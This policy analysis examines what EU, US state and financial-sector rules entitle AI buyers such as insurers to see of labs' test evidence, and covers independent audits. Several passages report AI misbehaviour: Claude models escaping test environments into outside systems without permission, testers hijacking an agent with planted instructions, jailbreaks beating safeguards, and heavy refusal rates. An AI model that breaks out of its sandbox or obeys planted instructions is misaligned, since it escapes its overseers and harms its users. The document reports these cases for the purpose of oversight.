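Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a lab must prepare two sets of documents about a general-purpose model. The first describes how the lab trained and tested the model and gives the evaluation results. For the most capable models, it also covers red teaming. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask for this set, and they must keep it confidential. The second set is for companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model while protecting trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the Act as amended in July 2026.

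The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the builders' set. These include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the technical means of integrating it. The lab must also describe the data it used for training, testing and validation, including where it came from. Annex XII doesn't mention test results, so a lab could send a complete file without any attack success rates.

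A builder could reasonably argue that Article 53 entitles it to more, since it can hardly understand a model's limitations without knowing how often planted instructions work on it. But the lab could reply that its public system card already provides this understanding, and could refuse to hand over transcripts on the grounds that they contain trade secrets.

Under Article 53, only companies that build AI systems on a lab's model have the right to ask for the Annex XII file. An insurer that writes its own claims tool on a lab's API and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider of an AI system, so it can ask for the file. If the insurer buys a finished claims tool, the software company has that right instead. An insurer whose staff only use a lab's chat product has no right to anything under Article 53, even if they paste in the same medical reports that a claims tool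 would process.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and labs have until August 2027 to document models they released earlier. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine labs for breaches.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which labs can use to help show that they comply with the law. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, archived by AGORA, commits signatories to keeping their documentation up to date and giving builders the relevant information. Signatories also agree to answer builders' requests for further information about a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. An insurer that builds its own tool can use this commitment to ask specifically about prompt injection. A separate chapter covers safety testing, and the full reports under that chapter go to the AI Office.

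### High-risk uses in the EU

A company that only uses AI will get more under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to give deployers instructions that include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing. Deployers would be entitled to these results, but not to the evidence behind them.

The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

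The insurer's claims model may fall outside them even then. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims handling. An insurer could therefore have a right to test results for the model that prices its health policies but not for the one that helps decide claims.

The Omnibus also strengthened Article 25, which covers a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. If an insurer sets up a lab's general chat product to price health policies, the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The lab must then supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. Those failure modes would naturally include the prompt injections that worked in the lab's own tests, so Article 25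 would bring a buyer closer to red-team evidence than any other part of the Act.

However, the lab owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. It can do this with one sentence in its terms, and it has a strong incentive to. Under a different paragraph, a company that builds a high-risk system on a lab's model must sign an agreement with the lab specifying the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The Act leaves the details to the parties, so a large insurer would probably get more information and access than a small one. All of Article 25 is subject to the same delay.

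### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires these developers to publish two kinds of document, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

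One is a framework in which the lab explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests models against them, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. A lab that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This helps with the second condition for auditability, that the lab state its criteria in advance, because an assessor can compare the date of a change with the date of a test. But a lab can still choose a threshold as vague as Anthropic's CB-2.

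The other is a transparency report, which the lab must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It includes summaries of the lab's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and a description of how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The law has therefore mostly made an existing practice mandatory, but the requirement still has some value. A lab that released a covered model weeks before publishing its system card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would now probably be breaking the law.

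A summary can leave out nearly everything an auditor needs, because SB 53 doesn't require a lab to report the number of attempts, the grader's error rate or which checkpoint it tested. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of what worries an insurer. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, serious crimes by an unsupervised model or a model that escapes control. It would be a disaster for an insurer if a planted instruction made the model send a few thousand medical reports to a fraudster, but the incident almost certainly wouldn't meet this definition.

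Labs may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These duties cover only passages that a lab cut from a document, and most red-team transcripts never appear in the document. A lab could therefore delete the transcripts behind a summary without breaching this rule, although an auditor would need them more than the redacted text.

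Some information goes only to officials. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, usually every three months. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office, generally within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so an insurer will not be able to tell which incidents involved its supplier.

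*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law that relies on labs to disclose their evidence and empowers government bodies to verify it. That is a fair account of the law's aim, but the regular reports that officials receive under SB 53 are also summaries, and nobody can verify a success rate from a summary. The Carnegie report concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

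New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Legislators rewrote it in early 2026, and the new text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) copies much of SB 53 almost word for word, with the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same summaries and the same grounds for redaction. Developers must report critical incidents faster than under SB 53, within 72 hours, and describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework. The detail requirement could produce fuller frameworks, but it doesn't cover test results.

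An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential reports. The department also supervises insurers, so it may soon hold information about an insurer's AI supplier that the insurer can't see. The Act lets the office share reports with other government bodies but gives it no similar power to share them with the companies it regulates.

Neither state gives customers a separate right. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use models, or build on them, are not frontier developers. The insurer therefore has no reporting duties, but it has only the same access as any other reader of the lab's website. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety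 Law*.

### Colorado

Colorado's new law is more useful to customers because it requires some developers to give them documents directly. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that legislators dropped the annual impact assessments and general duty of care that the earlier Colorado AI Act would have required. Developers therefore have to help deployers use the technology properly and explain adverse decisions to consumers, but they no longer have to support a formal assessment by the deployer.

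The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision, including decisions on insurance claims. A tool that suggests which claims to pay would be covered if the insurer gave its suggestions real weight, but one that only summarises medical reports for a person to read probably would not be.

The developer of a covered tool must tell deployers about:

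- its intended uses and known harmful uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, and when not to use it
- how to use and monitor it, and how to have a person review its output
- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to consumers

If the developer withholds any of that last kind of information, it must say so. It must also notify deployers of material updates, which can include changes to a model's parameters or default settings. This is close to what the insurer's lawyers would want in a clause on model changes, but the developer only has to give notice "within a reasonable time", so the insurer may have no chance to test the new version first. Developers must keep compliance records, including version identifiers and changelogs, for at least three years. An auditor could use these to establish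 which version the insurer was using on a given day.

None of this is test evidence. A developer that knows its tool sometimes follows planted instructions should disclose this as a known risk, but it doesn't have to say how often it happens or show anyone the test transcripts.

The law may not apply to the lab. A company that makes a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in a covered tool, and it does not count if someone builds the component into such a tool without the company's actual knowledge. A lab that sells a general-purpose API can argue that it did none of these things. The insurer could weaken this argument by naming claims handling in the contract. Even then, the law refers to deployers of a covered tool "developed by the developer", and a lab could say that it developed only the model.

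An insurer in Colorado is therefore in the opposite position to one in the EU. The vendor owes it documentation if it buys a finished claims tool, but it may be owed none if it builds the tool itself. California's privacy rules on automated decisions place no comparable duties on developers and don't cover insurance as a domain (DLA Piper, 2026).

### Financial firms and government agencies

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025, gives buyers the strongest right of access. When a technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must cooperate with inspections. A model that helps an insurer decide claims could well count as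 supporting such a function, because paying claims is central to an insurer's business.

It is less certain whether these rights extend to red-team transcripts. DORA deals with outages, cyberattacks and other threats to a firm's operations. An attack hidden in a claimant's PDF is such a threat, so an insurer would have a good argument for inspecting the lab's prompt-injection tests, but a much weaker one for inspecting tests of whether the model can help design a pathogen. DORA also allows the parties to agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A lab would probably offer its SOC 2 report, which doesn't contain red-team results.

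DORA makes the financial firm responsible for obtaining these terms. If the lab refuses to sign, the insurer can't sue for access, but it also can't lawfully use the service for a critical function.

US banks have less to rely on. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats validating a vendor's model as an important part of managing risk. It advises banks to understand the model's design, development data and performance, while acknowledging that vendors may withhold code, data and methods. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving"; otherwise the guidance would be a good basis for questions about a system card. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion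 in assets. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

The agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties still applies to a bank buying a frontier model. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) describes it as "a strong foundation". It covers due diligence, contracts and monitoring for suppliers of all kinds, but it is addressed to banks and doesn't oblige a lab to answer their questions. The American Fintech Council (2026) describes a request, in an industry report, for examiners not to criticise banks for failing to obtain information that dominant vendors, including AI providers, don't make commercially available.

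A small bank can't force a large lab to open its files, so the industry has a point. But if examiners agreed, a lab could free its customers from having to ask for something by not offering it to anyone. It would be better for examiners to accept the lab's refusal as a fact and ask how the bank limited its use of the model as a result.

Insurers in the United States answer mainly to state regulators. Many states have adopted the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' 2023 model bulletin. Under it, insurers should seek contract terms, where appropriate and available, that let them audit AI vendors or receive reports from qualified auditors. The word "available" gives an insurer some protection if it asks and the lab refuses.

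Federal agencies are large customers with their own procurement rules. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office tells agencies buying large language models to ask for an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report problems, and a model, system or data card. Agencies can ask for more, including information on evaluations. These requests are meant to check that models meet the administration's principles on truthfulness and political neutrality, so any extra evidence may have little to do with security. Private buyers have no rights under the memo, and labs already publish most of the basic documents.

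### If a published claim is false

A buyer that can't check a lab's claims may take some comfort from the penalties for false ones. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a lab's compliance with its own framework, unless the lab made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. New York has the same ban, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to labs with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is at most 0.2% of a lab's revenue for the year.

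Customers can't sue under the New York law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that in California, too, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, though the law there doesn't expressly rule out private lawsuits.

The wording of labs' claims also makes them hard to prove false. If a lab searched very briefly and reported finding no critical jailbreak, a prosecutor could argue that the statement was misleading, but would need the records of the search to show how short it was.

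General consumer-protection law covers a wider range of claims. The Federal Trade Commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before advertising it, so a lab that cites a test result on its sales page should have the test on file. This rule is useful because it applies before publication, but the lab has to show the file to the commission, not to its customers.

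According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations, which concern consumers rather than corporate buyers. But lawsuits like these can force a company to hand over internal records, so some of OpenAI's safety tests may eventually become public.

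An insurer could also bring its own claim for misrepresentation. It would generally have to show that the lab made a false statement of fact and that the insurer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Standard contracts often include a statement that the customer hasn't relied on anything outside the agreement, which is another reason to attach the system card to the contract.

Under securities law, once Anthropic's share registration takes effect, people who buy the shares could sue over a material misstatement in it, such as a false figure for how much of the company's code Claude writes. The banks underwriting the sale could be liable too. Their main defence is that they investigated properly, so they have a strong incentive to ask for the data behind the figure before the sale. Their investigation may be the closest thing to an outside check on any of the economic claims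 labs have made about themselves, but it is done for the share sale, and an insurer considering Claude won't see the findings.

All these laws give labs a reason to be truthful. They don't help a risk committee that has to decide next week whether a particular number is right, because the evidence comes out only if someone investigates or sues.

### Economic research

The disclosure rules concern safety, security and compliance, and none requires a lab to publish economic research or show anyone the data behind it. Annex XII doesn't mention effects on jobs. The reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could publish a mistaken estimate of how much claims adjusters use AI without violating either law. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators note that companies study the impacts of their own technology and that the public would benefit from more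 information about what frontier AI can do, but they didn't require companies to publish those studies.

Colorado's law covers documents about a particular tool, and DORA's audit right covers a service the insurer has bought. Neither would entitle the insurer to see the conversations behind the Anthropic Economic Index, most of which belong to other customers.

Only the general laws against false statements cover a lab's economic research, and only in some settings. A lab that advertised a productivity gain would need evidence for it, and investors could sue the company over a figure in its share registration. A labour-market paper that doesn't promote a product is probably subject to neither rule. An insurer that uses such a paper to plan its staffing has fewer legal rights to check it than to check almost anything else the lab provides.

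| Rule | Who holds the right | What they can see | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII (since August 2025) | Companies that build on the model | Technical description, use policy, information on test data | No test results required, and nothing for companies that only use a model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027 for Annex III uses) | Deployers of high-risk systems, and companies that create them | Tested accuracy and robustness for deployers; failure modes and technical access for some creators | Claims handling is probably not high-risk, and a lab can forbid high-risk uses |
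| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | The public | Framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk tests | No transcripts, and most business risks fall outside it |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public | Much the same as in California | Same as in California |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027, unless delayed) | Deployers of tools sold for consequential decisions | Intended uses, known limitations, notice of updates | No test results, and it may not reach a general-purpose lab |
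| DORA (since January 2025) | EU financial firms, their auditors and regulators | Access, inspection and audit | Critical functions only, through the contract; unclear for red-team files |
| US bank guidance (2023 and 2026) | Nobody, since it only guides banks | Whatever the bank can negotiate | The 2026 model guidance excludes generative AI |
| US federal procurement memo (December 2025) | Federal agencies | Use policy and model, system or data card, sometimes more | No rights for private buyers |
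| Laws against false statements | Regulators, investors and some customers | Evidence from an investigation or lawsuit | Usually too late for the purchase decision |

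## Independent review of a lab's claims

An insurer with no right under its contract or the law to see a lab's files can still rely on a reviewer to whom the lab gives access. It probably won't hire the reviewer itself. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the simplest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more, which is hard to justify on a contract worth $400,000 a year. Many customers would have to share one review. Labs now arrange most such work under private contracts and can heavily influence its scope, its timing and what becomes public.

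### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The higher the level, the less the reader has to take on trust. Auditors at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate deception, which the upper two levels are meant to detect.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access and scope | What the reader still takes on trust | What the auditor might conclude |
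|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | One system through its API, in several versions and with filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the lab says about itself | A three-week test found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | One or more systems with some access to their internals, samples of logs, full safety arguments and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the lab isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the lab's tests, and the lab followed its release procedure |
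| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | The whole company, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The lab has made no large training runs that it didn't disclose |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | As for AAL-3, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | The lab is complying, even if it has tried hard to evade the checks |

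"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. The paper expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. It described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but said they might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon.

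An auditor could check OpenAI's 8.5% attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra more thoroughly at AAL-2 than at AAL-1. At AAL-1, the auditor could attack several checkpoints through the API, with the filters on and then off, and report whether the results looked similar, but would mostly have to accept OpenAI's account of the original test. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of OpenAI's own tests and look for signs that OpenAI had selected favourable results. They would also compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to check that customers get the model OpenAI tested.

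These checks would resolve most of an insurer's questions about the figure, so a buyer should want AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 mainly add protection against a lab that falsifies its records. That protection matters a great deal to a government verifying a treaty, but less to an insurer choosing between suppliers.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 is too weak to count as an audit in some other professions. They include it because it is still better evidence than a self-assessment. An insurer that hears a lab has "passed an audit" should therefore first ask which level the audit was.

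### How a correct audit can mislead

The narrow scope of most reviews is a problem at every level below AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a finding about one component as a finding about the whole. They describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a version built for another customer has weaker protections.
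- The lab changes a filter, a system prompt or a tool after the audit, and the model behaves differently although its weights are the same.
- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but causes harm once someone connects it to tools and lets it work through a long task.
- The public API is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights aren't, and a thief who steals the weights can run them without any safeguards.

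The second and third pose the greatest risk to an insurer. Its claims tool may be able to send emails or approve payments, and an auditor who tested the model in a chat window would learn little about how it handles those actions. An audit of the lab can't show that the insurer's own tool is safe, but an audit of the tool isn't fully credible unless someone has also audited the underlying model.

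Brundage and colleagues respond by asking auditors to examine the whole company: its models, computing hardware and decision-making. That makes sense for someone worried about a catastrophe, but a narrow audit may serve a buyer better, provided the report states its limits clearly. The insurer would learn much less about planted instructions from an opinion that a lab manages risk well overall than from a review of the 1,810 attacks behind the 8.5%.

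Audits can also go out of date before they are finished. By the end of a six-month AAL-2 audit of Fable 5, Anthropic would already have replaced the model twice. Company practices change more slowly, so audits of them can stay current for longer. For other audits, Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the model version, its safeguards and how customers access it, and to lapse or drop a level when any of these changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

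### Reviews in 2025

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In the report, published in October 2025, Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR read a version with fewer redactions than the public one. It agreed with the overall conclusion, objected to parts of the argument, and published its review on its own website.

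Customers could therefore read a lab's claim alongside a qualified outsider's objections, which is still rare. But METR assessed Anthropic's reasoning without rerunning the tests behind it, and Anthropic had by then released newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The report's subject, sabotage, also had little to do with insurance. A model that quietly misread medical reports would cause claimants a lot of trouble but fall well outside the report's definition of sabotage.

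OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. Each ran its own safety tests through the other's API over several weeks, with some safeguards relaxed, and published its findings in August 2025. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Claude or better. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but got more wrong.

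An insurer could have used that last result, since it would probably prefer a claims model that admits it doesn't know. The exercise was also cheap, and both labs had testers who knew what to look for. Independence was a bigger problem, because both labs gained from finding faults in a competitor's product, though both also knew that the competitor was about to publish findings about theirs. These incentives may roughly cancel out, but an accountant wouldn't accept that as a safeguard. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the results appeared, so they didn't cover its newest model.

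A third example from that year shows a small improvement in reporting that any lab could copy. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it had estimated worst-case misuse, then listed which of their recommendations it had adopted and which it had turned down. Readers could see what the experts would have done differently without access to dangerous material.

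### Government testing

Government testers have had some of the deepest access. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Both institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited. Since then, according to Brundage and colleagues, a few government collaborations have included access to models' chains of thought and internal documents.

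OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with instructions planted for the agent to read, and took control of its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within a business day. Without that post, customers would have had no way of knowing that they had been exposed or that the problem had been fixed.

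The arrangement has since become more formal and less open. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported. Labs take part voluntarily. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days, and that the order also encourages labs to give certain operators of critical infrastructure early access. Those operators may be the only customers with an official route to a model before it goes on sale. A month is enough time for AAL-1 work but not for AAL-2.

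Three months later, the framework for these reviews still wasn't public. In a September 9 letter to the president, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for its release. The government has good reason to keep some findings secret, particularly those about weapons, but it is harder to see why it needs to withhold the criteria. Without them, a customer who hears that a model went through federal review can't tell what the model had to do to pass.

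### Who edits the report

The newest private reviews have tested models closer to the ones on sale, but labs still have a lot of control over what is published. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its launch, but Anthropic could edit the summary. Gray Swan's test of Astra reached customers through OpenAI's system card, so OpenAI chose how to present it.

A lab should have some chance to respond, because outside reviewers make mistakes too. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the lab correct factual errors and add missing context at set points, and keeping a record of its comments so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. METR could do something similar by publishing a list of Anthropic's edits, which would take little extra work for a short summary.

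Faults that a lab fixes during the review raise a related difficulty. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and labs to cooperate, with time for repairs before publication. This gives new customers a better product. But an insurer that had been running the earlier version for months would also want to know what the auditor found before the repair, because it might need to re-examine old claims.

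### When the lab pays

A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to soften its findings. Accountants have long had this problem, and Enron and Wirecard both collapsed after years of favourable audit opinions. Unpaid reviewers can face similar pressure, since METR depends on labs for early access even when it takes no money from them.

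The usual safeguards limit the harm from auditors' conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on the result, disclosure of financial ties, no consulting work for the same client, and a cooling-off period for people who move between labs and auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, the first set of standards for this kind of evaluation, already includes the rule on fees and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts.

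Accounting rules meant to keep auditors from depending on any one client will also be difficult to apply to audits of frontier labs. These rules often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A specialist firm whose only clients were six frontier labs, each paying the same, would get about 17% of its fees from each. To keep a single $1 million audit below 10%, a firm needs more than $10 million in total fees. Large accounting firms easily exceed that but have fewer people who know how to attack a model. They could subcontract that work, but they might then be lending their name to an audit that someone else did. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead auditor personally sign the findings, because studies have found that this improves financial audits.

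The experts are few and often change employers. Ziosi co-wrote a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law. One contributor to that report has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives labs' incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work if labs had to buy audits. That is a reason to look closely at the co-authors' claim that private firms should do most of the auditing. It doesn't make their argument wrong, and people who have done evaluations know best what access they lacked.

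Excluding everyone with a connection to a lab would leave too few auditors, so the paper proposes letting recent lab employees work on narrow technical questions but not lead an audit, and barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the lab. It also argues that by the end of 2026 the field should start moving away from having companies pay for their own audits, before that arrangement becomes too established to change.

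### The Illinois audit

Illinois has gone the furthest in law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The computing power and revenue thresholds are the same as California's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as adding independent verification to laws that had relied on documents written by the labs.

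The Act bars the lab and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor has to list the people who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how it managed them. The Act sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how much of the auditor's income may come from one lab. The lab picks the auditor and pays it directly, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues hoped the field would move away from.

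Under the Act, Illinois will divide the cost of administering the law among large developers and charge them fees to cover it. If the legislature extended those fees to cover audits and had a state office assign the auditors, the labs would still pay for the audits but would no longer choose who conducts them.

The lab must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted copies of whatever it published under the Act. But it may require the auditor to read the material on the lab's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are reasonable for a file on pathogens. If the lab applied them to everything, the auditor would leave with few working papers, and nobody could later check how the auditor reached its conclusion.

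#### Compliance or behaviour

The Illinois audit checks whether a lab has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on safety frameworks and disclosure. The auditor also describes any material deviations and assesses the lab's internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to attack a model or rerun the lab's tests. If a lab's framework requires a biological weapons test before each release, the auditor would check that the test took place and that the lab acted on the result. A vague framework would be easier to comply with, much as a company with undemanding controls can get a clean SOC 2 report.

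However, the section the auditor has to check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took this seriously would have to look at the evidence behind such statements. For "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", that could mean asking for the record of the search. It is uncertain whether auditors will read their duty so broadly, because doing so would make their work longer and more expensive, and the lab is paying. Even the broad reading would leave out most of an insurer's concerns, since the Act defines catastrophic risk as narrowly as California's law does.

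The Act also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants wrote those for other subjects. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI has no accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against. Illinois still had reason to act now, because an auditor can already check whether a lab follows its own published framework, and standards in other industries improved through use. But the first audits will differ a lot, so an insurer shouldn't treat clean reports on two labs as equivalent.

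#### What customers will see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The copy will be more useful to a buyer than the summary, because the report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor examined. The lab makes the redactions, on much the same grounds as in California. The attorney general may also ask for the report, but apparently only in redacted form, although another passage of the Act is written as if the state could hold an unredacted version.

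Customers can't sue under the Act, and it doesn't make the auditor answerable to them. So the insurer may read the report without knowing whether it can legally rely on it. The Act also sets no deadline for an auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

The penalties are as modest as New York's. A lab that skips the audit can be fined at most $1 million for a first offence, about what Brundage and colleagues think a single AAL-2 audit would cost. That fine alone would hardly deter a lab that wanted to keep auditors out, though the publicity probably would, especially if the lab sells to banks and insurers.

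#### New York

Unlike the Illinois law, New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an audit. Some accounts say it does, probably because early drafts included an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois duty has no counterpart in California or New York, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also call the Illinois requirement unique.

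Levi and colleagues give a threshold of 100 casualties, but New York's amended law has 50, so they seem to have compared Illinois's law with New York's original text. This doesn't affect the answer, because Davis Wright Tremaine compared Illinois's law with the amended version, S. 8828, and also lists the audit among the features Illinois added. The New York law that takes effect in January requires a lab to report how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and the lab can truthfully report that none did.

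### The White House Accord

Most of the large American labs have promised to hire outside auditors well before Illinois makes them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or other senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

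1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
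4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer responds to actual incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

Banks have long used a similar design, in which internal audit and a board committee check the work of the people who run the controls. It goes further than Illinois in one way, since the auditor has to decide whether controls work as well as whether they exist, which for a filter against attacks means having someone attack it.

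But the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms similarly. The auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes a report for customers. An insurer could ask for such a report in its contract, and a lab that has already paid for the audit would have less excuse to refuse.

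Desai, whose firm sells assessments of this kind, objects that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One lab could keep its promise by giving a team of specialists months of access, and another by paying a consultancy to read its policies. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts before work begins, published methods and an outside check on audit quality.

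Stricter rules on who may audit would bring business to established firms such as Desai's, but that doesn't weaken the objection. The Accord's defenders can point out that a two-page document is too short to contain an auditing standard, and that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The companies could build on AEF-1, which already covers payment and conflicts of interest.

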